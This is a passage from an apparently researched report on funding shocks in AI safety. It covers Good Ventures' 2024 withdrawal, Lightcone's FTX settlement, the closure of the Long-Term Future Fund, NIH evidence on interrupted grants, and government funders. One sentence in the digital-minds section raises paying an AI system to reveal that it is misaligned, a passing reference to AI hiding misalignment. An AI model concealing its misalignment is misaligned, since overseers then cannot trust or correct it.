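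Some risk remains if a donor borrows heavily against shares and keeps giving while unable to repay the loans, or if the company turns out to be a fraud. A gift made directly by a company would also fall outside the exemption. If an ordinary employee gives away shares earned at a solvent business, a later crash could prevent their next grant but would be unlikely to force the return of one already paid.

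## When a funder withdraws by choice

FTX's grantees lost their funder because it ran out of money. A funder that still has money can also cause a shock by changing what it supports. It may move to other causes, decide that some work harms its reputation too much, or raise its standards, as Open Philanthropy did in late 2022. Grantees normally keep the money they already have, but a refused renewal can be as unexpected as a funder's bankruptcy.

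How a withdrawal affects a grantee depends a lot on how long the grantee has between hearing the news and running out of money. Suppose a group has $450,000 in savings and spends $250,000 a month, $150,000 of which comes from its main funder. If that funder stops paying, the savings fill the gap for three months, which is as long as a single Coefficient Giving investigation often takes. A final grant worth six months of the usual support would extend that to nine months, and the managers could approach several funders before dismissing anyone. The MacArthur Foundation gave long notice and final grants when it left nuclear security.

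### What Good Ventures dropped in 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. It also stopped expanding into new causes by default, though it still planned to give more overall. Open Philanthropy's giving across all causes had passed $750 million in 2023, so the cuts probably came to less than $40 million a year.

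Good Ventures had already told the immediately affected grantees, but it didn't say publicly how much notice they had or whether they got final grants. In *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures* (2024), Open Philanthropy's Alexander Berger apologised to them for the "negative surprise" and for his organisation's failure to anticipate it better. For some grantees, this was closer to an abrupt exit than a planned one.

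The foundation said it withdrew because each new area took a lot of its leaders' time and energy. It made the decision without Open Philanthropy's staff and said the decision did not reflect the value of the work. Some readers doubted this explanation. One asked why research on digital minds would need more of the leaders' attention than technical safety research.

In the comments on Berger's post, Moskovitz said that energy, attention and political influence were scarcer for him than money, and that supporting work he wasn't convinced by used up more of them. He thought "PR risk" was too narrow a name for the problem, but reputation was clearly part of it. In 2019 he had funded a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, yet many people in the city blamed him. He concluded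 that giving through an intermediary wouldn't protect him.

### Which AI work fell outside its scope

Neither organisation published a full list. Berger named one example, research on whether digital minds (AI systems or other software that might have experiences) deserve moral consideration. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore this as a new area, but Good Ventures didn't plan to fund it.

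Other exclusions became clearer when Good Ventures relaxed them. On 1 October 2025, an update to Berger's post said that Good Ventures was again open to work on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, and some work on futurism and macrostrategy, which asks what matters most for humanity's long-term future. It would judge proposals in these last areas case by case.

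Good Ventures also stopped funding "rationality community building", meaning work to support the community around the LessWrong forum. This account comes from Oliver Habryka, whose organisation lost funding as a result, but Moskovitz confirmed the main point, saying he no longer wanted to be responsible for that community, even if funding it did more good than harm on average.

Because technical safety research stayed in scope and Moskovitz wanted to give AI safety more of his attention, the field as a whole lost little, though a few groups lost a lot. A staff member at the research organisation Rethink Priorities guessed, in a reply to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures …*, that the change had cost the organisation significant funding for work on digital minds. It had raised some replacement money but had no long-term commitments.

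Whether research on digital minds counts as AI safety is debatable. One participant in the discussion argued that people could use what they know about an AI system's preferences to make deals with it, for example by paying it to reveal that it was misaligned. Another thought most questions about digital minds could wait until more capable AI was available to help answer them.

### What Open Philanthropy told other donors

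Berger wrote in 2024 that relying so heavily on one funder was a "structural risk", especially in work on global catastrophic risks. He invited anyone interested in funding research on digital minds to contact Open Philanthropy, and offered advice to philanthropists who wanted to put more than $1 million a year into new areas. He expected other donors to find better unfunded projects than before, because Good Ventures would now pass over more good ones.

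By October 2025, Coefficient Giving's advice to donors was more specific. It pointed them to conservative AI policy groups and to groups working on European policy, which would benefit from identifiably European funders. It had sometimes matched other donors' gifts one-to-one to encourage grantees to find more funders. In policy work, it typically advised donors on their separate giving instead of pooling their money, because a policy group's funders affect who will listen to it.

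All this mainly helped donors who were rich enough to get personal advice. One small donor asked Berger for a list of the dropped areas, and other readers had to piece one together from what they had heard. If Good Ventures wanted others to fill the gaps, it could easily have helped them by publishing the list.

### The donor's side

Moskovitz and Tuna are entitled to decide what they support, and a donor who pays for work without believing in it may not be a reliable funder for long. Disagreements between philanthropists and their foundations are common, according to *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026). Open Philanthropy could judge a project excellent and still be unable to fund it with Good Ventures' money.

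Moskovitz said he had first tried to exclude individual grants, but couldn't predict well enough which ones he would later regret. He didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgement on this enough either, so he excluded whole categories, knowing he would miss some valuable work.

Habryka called the result a blacklist of methods, associations and conclusions. He argued that Good Ventures should judge a project by its effect on AI risk, and worried that researchers would avoid unpopular ideas to protect their funding. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had created a chilling effect, but said he hadn't intended it and would try to reduce it.

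The two positions are easier to reconcile in a field with many large funders. If ten funders of similar size each refused a different tenth of the field's projects, every project could still apply to nine of them. When one funder supplies most of the money, its personal limits largely determine which projects get funded.

Voluntary withdrawals can also make rejections hard to interpret. Berger said that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for grants that might take up Good Ventures' limited attention. A rejected applicant might therefore have had a weak proposal, or a good one that the staff didn't think was worth raising with the donor. Other funders would sometimes be wrong to treat the rejection as a judgment of the proposal's quality.

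### Lightcone Infrastructure

Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum (a site for technical research) and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. Its three main funders were the FTX Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). It lost the Future Fund's support when FTX went bankrupt, Open Philanthropy chose to stop funding it, and for several years it could expect only half the usual money from SFF. Much of what follows comes from Habryka, Lightcone's chief executive, who wrote some of it while asking for donations. Grant records and court filings support parts of his account.

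Lightcone was expanding quickly in 2022. It received about $4 million in grants from FTX that year, and Open Philanthropy recommended another $4.5 million over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Lightcone Infrastructure*. That page marks its own record as having failed a source check. Lightcone bought a hotel for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million renovating it into Lighthaven.

According to Habryka, Lightcone had spent almost all of the FTX grants by the time FTX collapsed, mainly on its offices and websites. It had run out of money by early 2023, after paying for the renovation, and stayed in the red until about the third quarter. Habryka asked both remaining funders for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and SFF gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing liabilities.

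Open Philanthropy also began to withdraw that year. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* (2023) records $2.96 million over two years, with $2.59 million for LessWrong, Lightcone's main project, and exploratory work on new projects, and a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything else. On paper this was a planned exit, but Habryka remembers six months of delays, after which Open Philanthropy told him "out of the blue" that it wouldn't fund anything except LessWrong. The exit grant would cover about six weeks of Lightcone's spending at its later rate of $3 million a year.

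Individual donors helped Lightcone survive 2023. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb each gave $1 million. Lightcone's annual spending still fell from $8 million to $3 million.

### The lawsuit and the settlement

FTX's estate was meanwhile trying to reclaim its money. A court summoned Lightcone and its parent charity, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), in May 2024, according to a press report copied by Longterm Wiki. The estate wanted $4.9 million. This fits Habryka's account, in which the claim covered about $4 million in grants and a $1 million deposit that FTX had paid towards the hotel purchase. The estate called the deposit an unpaid loan. Habryka said the company that handled the sale still had the money and had been unable to reach anyone at FTX to return it.

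The estate also alleged that CFAR had ignored its messages for months in 2023. Habryka admitted ignoring some of them. Every lawyer he consulted had advised him to wait, but he later thought this advice was probably a mistake. Lightcone had offered the estate roughly $700,000, which he described as a large fraction of its assets, and the estate had refused without a counteroffer.

Lightcone eventually settled for $1.7 million, Habryka wrote in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024). That was a little over 40% of its FTX grants, whereas Effective Ventures repaid everything it had received from FTX in 2022. But Lightcone also spent $600,000 on legal fees, or about another 15% of the grants, and the case took up most of Habryka's energy for a year. Some critics thought Lightcone should have tried harder to repay FTX's victims, who had got nothing in return for the grants.

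Jaan Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation paid the $1.7 million, partly as an advance on later donations. Tallinn expects to pay only half of any grant that SFF's evaluators recommend for Lightcone until the amount he has withheld reaches $1.29 million, which would take $2.58 million in recommendations. About half of SFF's evaluators also have to stay out of decisions about Lightcone, often because they are friends with its staff, and this further reduces what Lightcone receives.

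### Raising money from the public

Good Ventures' 2024 decision ended Lightcone's grants from Open Philanthropy. Habryka said most of Open Philanthropy's AI staff still thought LessWrong was well worth funding. One of them, Eli Rose, publicly called its past effects strongly positive, but guessed that the benefit of each extra dollar falls off faster there than at many other grantees. Habryka roughly estimated that, after the two withdrawals and the advance, Lightcone could count on a sixth of its earlier support.

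Lightcone therefore asked its users for donations. In late 2024 it had about $200,000 in the bank and needed $3 million for the next 12 months, including a $1 million interest payment on Lighthaven that it had already postponed. It offered donors a plaque on a bench for $1,000, then doubled the price because it didn't have enough benches.

The appeal succeeded, with donations in 2025 roughly matching the $3.1 million that Lightcone needed beyond its earnings. Lighthaven's income also rose, from about $1.8 million in 2024 to $3.2 million. Lightcone now had many donors and a real business, so no single withdrawal could do as much damage as before. But at the end of 2025 it again had less than a month of runway, and Habryka expected to close it if he couldn't raise at least $1.4 million. Tallinn's earlier advance also cut SFF's matching contribution to that fundraiser from 25% of other donations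 to 12.5%.

Although Moskovitz has refused to fund Lightcone, he planned to contribute to the first round of Lightcone Commons, the grantmaking platform that Habryka launched in 2026.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

A small grantmaker can run short of money just as its grantees can, and then it has to turn more of them away. Starting in 2017, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made over 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026). The average grant was about $43,000, and many recipients had never received a grant before.

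The LTFF relied on larger donors. In 2023 Open Philanthropy stopped supporting it directly and instead matched other people's donations, up to $3.5 million, until early 2024. Matching can magnify a shortage, because under a one-to-one match, a fund that raises $100,000 less from the public receives $200,000 less in total.

*A qualitative case for LTFF* estimates that $1 million pays for about ten years of one person's work. At that rate, the extra $450,000 a month that the LTFF's managers wanted in September 2023 would have paid for about four and a half years of work each month. The essay argues that the fund needed well over $1 million a year to do its job, which included giving researchers outside the big AI companies a source of money independent of those companies.

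Its grantmaking did shrink. It recommended $13 million in grants in the 16 months from January 2022, but its AI safety grants came to about $4 million in 2024, and Manifund puts its 2025 giving at $1.2 million. These figures don't all cover the same cause areas, but the fall is too large for that to explain.

The LTFF closed in August 2026 because its managers had decided to step back and believed donors had trusted them personally to choose the grants, according to *Closing the LTFF* (2026). Lack of money doesn't seem to have been the final cause, since the fund still had about $3.7 million, three times Manifund's figure for the LTFF's giving in 2025. Some of the managers planned to continue making grants part-time through Lightcone Commons and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a smaller fund that members of the LTFF's team had started. Lowe Lundin now leads the Transformative AI Fund, which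 supports similar early-stage projects. Its team is new and will have to earn donors' trust again.

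## What lost funding does to researchers' careers

Some AI safety researchers live on grants instead of a salary. If a grant ends early or never arrives, they may need another job within weeks. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happened in AI safety after 2022. A few people have described their own experience, and economists have studied interrupted funding in health research in much more detail.

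### After the FTX collapse

Korbinian Kettnaker was the Cambridge student whose $158,000 grant never arrived. Reuters reported that he began a PhD in the philosophy of computer science in October 2022 and expected it to take four years. Tuition was about £27,000 a year and he needed another £18,000 to live on, so the grant would have lasted roughly three years. He expected the money in time for his first end-of-term bill. When FTX failed, his college gave him until 31 January to find another funder. He couldn't, so he asked to put his place on hold and left on 1 February.

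Twelve weeks is very little time to replace a grant of that size. The Future of Life Institute's PhD fellowship in AI safety, which can pay for five years, stopped taking applications four days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Open Philanthropy's emergency programme accepted applications from grantees working on AI risk, biosecurity or effective altruism community building, so a philosopher of computer science might not have qualified. If grantees wanted to set their FTX money aside for creditors but were unsure whether to apply, Open Philanthropy encouraged them to do so, but warned them not to assume they would get funding.

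Reuters found at least 20 researchers at leading universities with Future Fund grants of more than $100,000 each. One grantee thought, based on the size of online groups, that hundreds of students had received $10,000 to $50,000. These figures cover all the fund's causes and include people who had already received their money, so they show how widely academics relied on the fund but not how many AI safety researchers lost income.

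Open Philanthropy's $753,162 for career transitions is the closest available figure to a total for individuals, but Open Philanthropy doesn't say how many people shared it. It would have covered about 30 people at $25,000 each, or ten at $75,000. Some FTX grantees may instead have used Open Philanthropy's ordinary programme for career changes, which was much larger, at $6.76 million over 2022–2024, according to its *Support for career development and transitions*. Receiving a transition grant also doesn't mean that someone left the field, because the money could have paid for a few months of job hunting before they joined another safety group.

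For some people, losing funding did much more harm than a gap in income. *From Passion to Depression and Pessimism* is an anonymous account by someone who left a good job and moved to another city for funded work in the effective altruism movement. After their main funder collapsed, they became severely depressed, felt that nobody in the movement had reached out, and returned home to try to start again as a freelancer. The post doesn't name the funder, though commenters assumed it was FTX, and it doesn't make clear whether the work was on AI.

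Volunteers had set up peer support and a job-matching service for FTX grantees. One commenter on the post suggested that somebody should have contacted every grantee individually. That would have been feasible, since the fund had made only 262 grants and investments by June 2022.

Independent researchers also leave when no funder has failed. *I'm leaving AI alignment* describes four years of trying to become an alignment researcher, with nine months of funding between January 2019 and January 2020. It calls funding the main requirement "because it enables everything else", but doesn't blame other people for how things turned out. Some of the people who left after November 2022 would probably have left anyway, and personal accounts can't show how many.

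### Who had the least protection

A doctoral student who loses an outside grant can lose their university place as well as their income, because the fees are still due. But their supervisor may have other grants, or their department may be able to offer paid teaching.

The Long-Term Future Fund's average grant was about $43,000, which doesn't leave an independent researcher much to save if it has to cover a year's rent and food. A researcher whose renewal is three months late may therefore have to take other work, even if the funder eventually approves it.

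Staff at a funded organisation are better protected from a small shock because their employer may have savings or other donors. ARC, for example, had other supporters willing to replace its FTX grant. Staff are less safe if their employer shares a main funder with every other group that might hire them. If Coefficient Giving cut its budget sharply, many experienced people could be looking for the same few jobs at once.

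Independent researchers and students were probably the most exposed in 2022, when one funder failed but the largest survived. A shock at Coefficient would put far more salaried staff at risk.

### What headcounts leave out

Rough public estimates suggest that the field grew from about 400 full-time workers in 2022, the year FTX failed, to about 1,100 in 2025. The number of technical workers rose from about 300 to about 600. Part of this apparent growth may come from better counting, especially outside technical research. The 2025 list includes 489 governance, policy and advocacy workers, and about 290 of them were at organisations that already existed in 2022, when the estimate for all such work was only 100.

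Even an accurate total would show only the difference between arrivals and departures:

people in 2025 = people in 2022 + arrivals − departures

The number of technical workers rose by about 320, from 300 to 620. In that time, 320 people could have arrived and nobody left, or 420 could have arrived and 100 left. Suppose the collapse had driven out 30 technical researchers, a tenth of the total. At the recent growth rate of about 21% a year, newcomers would have replaced them in roughly half a year, and a yearly count might show no fall.

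The newcomers also work at different organizations. About 240 of the 620 were at groups founded in 2023 or later, including 50 at the UK AI Security Institute. Some of them may be former FTX grantees who found better jobs, and others may not have heard of AI safety when FTX collapsed.

The biggest problem is that these figures mostly cover staff at known organisations. They include very few independent researchers and miss many academics whose groups don't call their work AI safety. Someone who lived on an FTX grant in 2022 and then became a software engineer might not appear in either year's figure. Counting papers doesn't solve this. The number of AI safety papers at major machine learning conferences has risen more than a hundredfold since 2019, so a person who stops publishing is easy to miss in a total growing that fast.

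### How to trace the FTX grantees

No published study appears to have followed the careers of the Future Fund's grantees. A researcher could start from the fund's public grant list and use CVs, staff pages and publications to record each person's job just before the collapse, a year later and three years later. The study should record safety work at an AI company separately from other work there, because only people doing the other work have left the field.

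The study would also have to ask grantees whether their money had arrived, because the list doesn't include payment dates. Those who were paid before November 2022 could then be compared with those who weren't. The groups might differ in other ways (established professors may have received their money sooner, or later if their universities were slow with paperwork), so it would help to add people whom the Long-Term Future Fund supported at the same time.

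Many grantees would probably answer a survey. Rebecca Fielding-Miller's team at the University of California, San Diego, wrote to 1,918 researchers who had lost US health grants and got 941 replies, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH grant terminations had outsized effect on minority researchers, data suggest* (2026). Surveying FTX grantees would be harder, since someone who left the field unhappily in 2022 may not want to hear from anyone in it, and the public list of grants omits most of the small ones to students.

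The sample would also be small. Suppose that researchers traced all 76 AI grants the fund had counted by June 2022, that half of them were unpaid, and that about a fifth of the grantees had since left the field. The share who left would have to be about 18 percentage points higher in the unpaid group than in the paid group before chance became an unlikely explanation. With all 262 grants, the gap would still have to be about 10 points. The study could detect very serious damage but would probably miss a moderate effect.

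### Late grants in American health research

The best evidence on interrupted funding comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of the country's biomedical research. Its standard grant for an independent laboratory, the R01, lasts four or five years and can be renewed. Sometimes the renewal comes late, for example because Congress hasn't agreed on a budget.

*Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) used payment records from 31 universities to compare laboratories whose grant renewal was more than 30 days late with laboratories renewed on time. All of the late grants were eventually renewed, but laboratories with only one R01 grant still spent 52% less over the 16 months around the funding gap than those renewed on time. In the worst month they spent 96% less, and they took about nine months after the old grant expired to catch up. Most of the reduction was in payments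 to employees.

Laboratories with more than one R01 kept their spending stable. They employed somewhat fewer people for a time but could pay many of their staff from another grant.

Staff who disappear from a grant's payroll may still have their jobs, since the university may pay them in some other way. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, therefore linked the university records to tax and earnings data. In laboratories with a single R01, a funding gap of more than 30 days raised the chance that a worker had no job in the United States by 3 percentage points, or 40%, which implies a rise from about 7.5% to 10.5%. Among graduate students and postdocs, the increase was 6.1 points. About half of the people pushed out of American jobs appear to have left the country for good, and those who kept working in the United States earned about 20% less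 than people in laboratories without a gap.

Tham and colleagues found no such effect in laboratories with several grants. This is strong evidence that a second grant protects careers, although NIH doesn't delay grants at random. It may renew its favourite projects first, so the interrupted laboratories could have been slightly weaker already. A 3-point effect is far too small to detect in a study of 262 FTX grants, so finding no difference there wouldn't mean that nobody had suffered.

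Tham counted only NIH grants, so the protection didn't require a second funder. A second grant helps with a delay as long as the two don't run out together, but it would help much less if NIH stopped paying. Similarly, an AI safety group with two grants from Coefficient is fairly well protected if one renewal is late, but has no protection if Coefficient decides to stop funding it.

Young scientists are the least likely to have a second grant. *Critical Shortfall in NIH Support for Medical Physics Research* (2026) reports that new investigators in medical physics mostly depend on their first R01 to set up a laboratory, while established investigators usually have several grants.

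### Narrow rejections

A rejection can also end a research career, even when the applicant narrowly missed funding. NIH scores its applications and funds those above a threshold, so scientists just above and just below it are very similar. Among junior scientists who applied between 1990 and 2005, 561 narrowly won funding and 623 narrowly missed it. The winners got an average of $1.3 million over five years. A near miss raised the chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system within ten years by about 12.6 percentage points.

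In the first five years, the scientists who stayed after a near miss published about as many papers per person as the winners, but 16.1% of their papers were among the most-cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. The departure of weaker scientists could explain some of this gap, but it remained even after a deliberately harsh adjustment that removed enough winners with few highly cited papers to make the departure rates equal.

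In a simple count of highly cited papers, the survivors' better results roughly offset the loss of those who left. That might reassure a funder, but it doesn't help the scientists who had to leave. The finding also probably doesn't apply to independent AI safety researchers. The NIH applicants were already qualified to lead research projects, and many were able to reapply and win NIH money later. Someone whose only income was the rejected grant has much less time to learn from the rejection.

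### When a whole field loses money

In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues studied sudden drops of at least 40% in US government funding for a narrow field of research. They followed about 18,000 people at 22 universities from 2001 to 2017, and compared those whose field had such a drop with those whose field never did. The affected researchers published about 15% fewer papers, and the lost papers were mainly basic, highly cited work. Their chance of starting a high-tech company fell by about 80% of the average rate, with the largest effect among graduate students and postdocs.

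These results held only for researchers who hadn't recently won a grant. Recent winners could wait for the money to return, much as an AI safety group with two years of runway could.

Companies replaced part of the lost money. Private funding rose by 29% in fields that had any, but researchers' total funding still fell by 14%. Researchers also became about twice as likely to be named on a patent, and the extra patents tended to be of lower quality and more often belonged to companies. Babina and colleagues think the main reason is that companies use contracts to keep control of what they pay for, while government grants usually leave researchers free to publish their results or use them to start a business.

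### The American cancellations of 2025

In 2025 NIH cancelled many grants before they were due to end, which resembles what happened at FTX more closely than a late renewal does. *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,291 cancellations between February and August, which withdrew $2.45 billion of the $5.08 billion awarded to those grants.

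They conclude that the cuts disproportionately affected early-career researchers, but their figures don't fully establish this. Doctoral students, postdocs and assistant professors held 630 of the cancelled grants, or 27%, while full professors held 1,044, and the comparison doesn't include grants that NIH didn't cancel. Still, losing a small grant can matter more to a student than losing a large one does to a professor. The typical student lost less than $20,000, which may have been most of that person's remaining income, whereas the typical professor lost over $600,000 but may well have had a permanent job.

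Some doctoral students didn't know for months whether they had lost their funding. *Patterns and implications of 2025 NIH-F31 grant terminations* (Jaramillo and Harkness, 2026) describes a series of freezes, appeals and reinstatements that kept changing the status of their fellowships. A student can't easily turn down another job while waiting for the result of an appeal.

It is too early to know what most of these people will do. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*, asked 916 doctoral students and postdocs in biomedicine about their plans soon after the changes began. Barely half thought they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than said they had thought so six months earlier. The share who expected to stay in the United States fell by 21 points. But many people who consider leaving a career don't do it, and some respondents may have remembered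 being more optimistic than they were.

In a later survey of nearly 1,000 NIH-funded researchers, more than a quarter had already laid off members of their laboratory and two-thirds had advised students to consider careers outside academic research, according to Developments Today's *The Scale of Disruption*. This is a second-hand account, and badly affected researchers may have been more willing to reply. Some of the people studying the damage also lost their funding. *The ship is going down and we are powerless* reports a survey of researchers in NIH training programmes that was part of a larger project whose grant NIH had cancelled.

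### When AI companies are hiring

The finding about single grants probably applies to AI safety with little change, because it concerns how long an employer can pay its staff. A nonprofit with one grant and no savings may even be more fragile than a university laboratory, which has a large institution behind it. Savings can serve the same purpose as a second grant, as they did at Redwood Research in 2024.

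The effects on pay and unemployment are less likely to apply in AI safety, at least for technical researchers. A biologist who loses a postdoc may have to accept a lower salary elsewhere, but an engineer who has spent two years testing language models could get a large raise by joining an AI company. A funding gap is therefore less harmful to the engineer but possibly more harmful to independent research. If a grant arrives six months late, the biologist might return, while the engineer would have to give up most of a new salary to do so.

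Whether AI safety loses the engineer depends on the new job. Someone who joins a company's safety team may do the same research with more computing power and better access to models. The headcount wouldn't change, since it includes such teams. But outside groups would have one fewer person who could criticise the company freely, and the company could decide which results to publish. Babina and colleagues' findings suggest that this is a real drawback, although they studied companies that sponsor university research, not companies that hire the researchers.

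Policy researchers, organisers and people without a record of technical work get fewer offers of this kind. They are probably closer to the position of the NIH trainees, and losing a grant may well mean lower pay or a different career.

Good alternative jobs can also disappear in a crisis. In March 2025 the University of Pennsylvania froze hiring and the University of California stopped new searches for faculty and staff, according to *Early career researcher responses to 2025 United States federal science funding disruptions*, so scientists who had lost grants had fewer places to go. AI companies could hire people who lost FTX money because the companies' business didn't depend on cryptocurrency. They might not be hiring if the next funding shock begins with a fall in the value of AI companies.

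## Governments and AI companies as funders

A researcher who loses a philanthropic grant may be able to get government funding or a job at an AI company, neither of which depends on Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune. But ministers can reorganise a programme they inherited, and a company can close a safety team whenever its leaders would rather spend the money on something else.

The best-known public programmes are institutes that employ their own researchers. They create jobs, but they don't help nonprofits pay their staff. Governments have to make grants or buy services to do that, and they usually spend much less on these than on their institutes.

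### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute tests new AI models for dangerous abilities and studies ways to make them safer. The British government has backed it with £360 million (about $480 million), according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The government has promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

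Neither figure is a yearly budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American testing centre's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which would make the British budget roughly £60 million. At that rate, the extra £120 million would last about two years, but the Treasury didn't specify in its announcement what period the money covers.

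Since early 2025, ministers have changed the institute's name and its place in government while giving it more money. In February 2025 they replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" and told it to focus more on security risks, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). Five months later the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, although the February changes had given alignment researchers reason to worry.

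A bigger change came in July 2026, when Andy Burnham's new government abolished the institute's parent department and moved the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* quotes Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warning that such reorganisations take 12 months, or about three generations of frontier AI models. The £120 million came three months later, so the move doesn't seem to have cost the institute funding, though it may have slowed its work.

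The institute has no regulatory power, so it also depends on AI companies to let it test unreleased models voluntarily. The companies don't tell its researchers how they trained the models. A company that disliked the institute's results could refuse access to its next model, and a larger budget wouldn't prevent that.

### Why government institutes lose staff

Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger told Smith that government AI safety institutes have "had a hard time keeping and retaining staff". He sees this as a reason for philanthropists to build expertise before governments are ready to regulate. Regulators could later hire the people philanthropists have trained.

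Pay is part of the problem. Staff below senior leadership at the UK's AI Security Institute can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. According to *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the institute tries to compensate with early access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power, and pension contributions worth 28.97% of base salary.

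Avoiding conflicts of interest can cost more than a lower salary. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 investors thought it might soon be worth $900 billion.

Berger's point needs some qualification for Britain. The institute had grown to more than 100 technical staff by 2026, according to the annual report of its former parent department, DSIT. It has lost senior people, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, but they didn't necessarily leave for money. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving calls the job his favourite so far and gives family reasons for moving back to California, where he planned to start a nonprofit. That nonprofit became Resolution, which Coefficient funds.

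### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project funds outside researchers, so it is much closer to a replacement for philanthropy. Its *Application Guidance* puts typical grants at £50,000 to £1 million per project, with computing power also available.

The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Institute staff shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers. Sixty projects, about one in 13 applications, won funding. Dividing the £27 million fund equally would give each project £450,000.

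The winners include economists at Yale and MIT who want to apply research on rules and incentives to the control of AI. A public call like this can reach people who have never dealt with the field's usual donors, but it is slow. The project opened in July 2025 and didn't announce its first grants until early 2026, so a group with enough money for six months could have run out while it waited.

OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the pool's money, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also partners. If OpenAI gave nothing to a later round and the other funders gave the same amounts, that round would be about a fifth smaller, but no grantee would lose its whole grant for that reason. The pool also gives researchers some independence because OpenAI doesn't choose the winners alone, so researchers who want to publish criticism of OpenAI have less to fear than if the company paid them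 directly.

### ARIA's cancelled £18 million award

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds ambitious research and gives its programme directors a lot of freedom. Its Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to show that AI systems could come with mathematical guarantees of safety.

ARIA planned to give £18 million to one nonprofit to develop the machine learning this would require. Its call for proposals described a project running from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027, with technical milestones and quarterly reports. ARIA cancelled the award shortly before applications closed. It had already paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

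David Dalrymple, who ran the programme, explains the decision to stop the competition in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Several successive AI models had been more capable than he expected, so he thought ordinary commercial progress would soon provide much of what the nonprofit was supposed to build. When he told two colleagues that the competition would probably end without a winner, one of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, suggested stopping it immediately. Dalrymple hadn't realised this was possible, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

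ARIA kept the £18 million within the programme and moved it to work on mathematical tools for checking software and other systems. The teams already doing that work kept their contracts, both then and when Dalrymple became an adviser and his colleague Nora Ammann took over as director.

The effect on a research group depended on whether it had a signed contract. The applicants lost their chance at about £9 million a year, more than most AI safety funders could offer them, though they had received some money for preparing their proposals, which philanthropic applicants rarely do. Dalrymple may well have been right that the project was no longer worth £18 million. His decision shows that fast AI progress can cause a funding shock by making a planned project look obsolete before it starts.

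Governments can also put pressure on research organisations they don't formally run. In August 2025, staff at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, complained to the charity regulator that the institute was at risk of collapse. The technology secretary wanted the institute, which receives £100 million from the government, to concentrate on defence, according to the BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus*. Little of the institute's work is AI safety research in the sense used here, but a safety group with one large public funder could face the same pressure.

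### Research grants in the United States and Europe

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) mainly funds university researchers. Its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, announced after FTX collapsed, offered up to $800,000 per project. Open Philanthropy supplied a quarter of the planned $20 million, so this government programme relied partly on the field's dominant private funder.

NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards, a little over half the planned total. The programme had a second deadline in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call. Researchers whose grants end can't renew through this programme, but they can apply to NSF's general programmes, where they compete with people from many other fields.

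American research grants used to be fairly secure once awarded. But federal rules let an agency end a grant that no longer fits its priorities, and NSF cancelled more than 1,500 grants in 2025, many of them on education, diversity or misinformation. AI safety wasn't a main target, and there seems to be no public count of the AI safety projects affected. Researchers could also lose grants because of where they worked, whatever their subject. That summer, NSF suspended about 300 grants at the University of California, Los Angeles, during a political dispute with the university, until a judge ordered it to restore them.

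Competition for the remaining federal research money may increase. The White House's senior science adviser told Congress in July 2026 that total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The government also pledged $5 billion for the use of AI in science, but this is different from funding research on how to make AI safe.

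The European Union sets longer budgets but makes funding decisions slowly. Its main research programme, Horizon Europe, runs from 2021 to 2027 and aims to sign grants within eight months of an application deadline. The European AI Office, which enforces EU rules on the most capable models, offered about €9 million in contracts in 2025 for technical help with AI safety. These contracts can provide useful income, but they pay for work the AI Office has specified, so they can't replace general grants that let a group choose its own research.

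### The American testing centre

The US government's counterpart to the British institute is much smaller. In 2025, the Commerce Department renamed it from the US AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the department describes it as industry's main contact in the government for testing and joint research. By November 2026, it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

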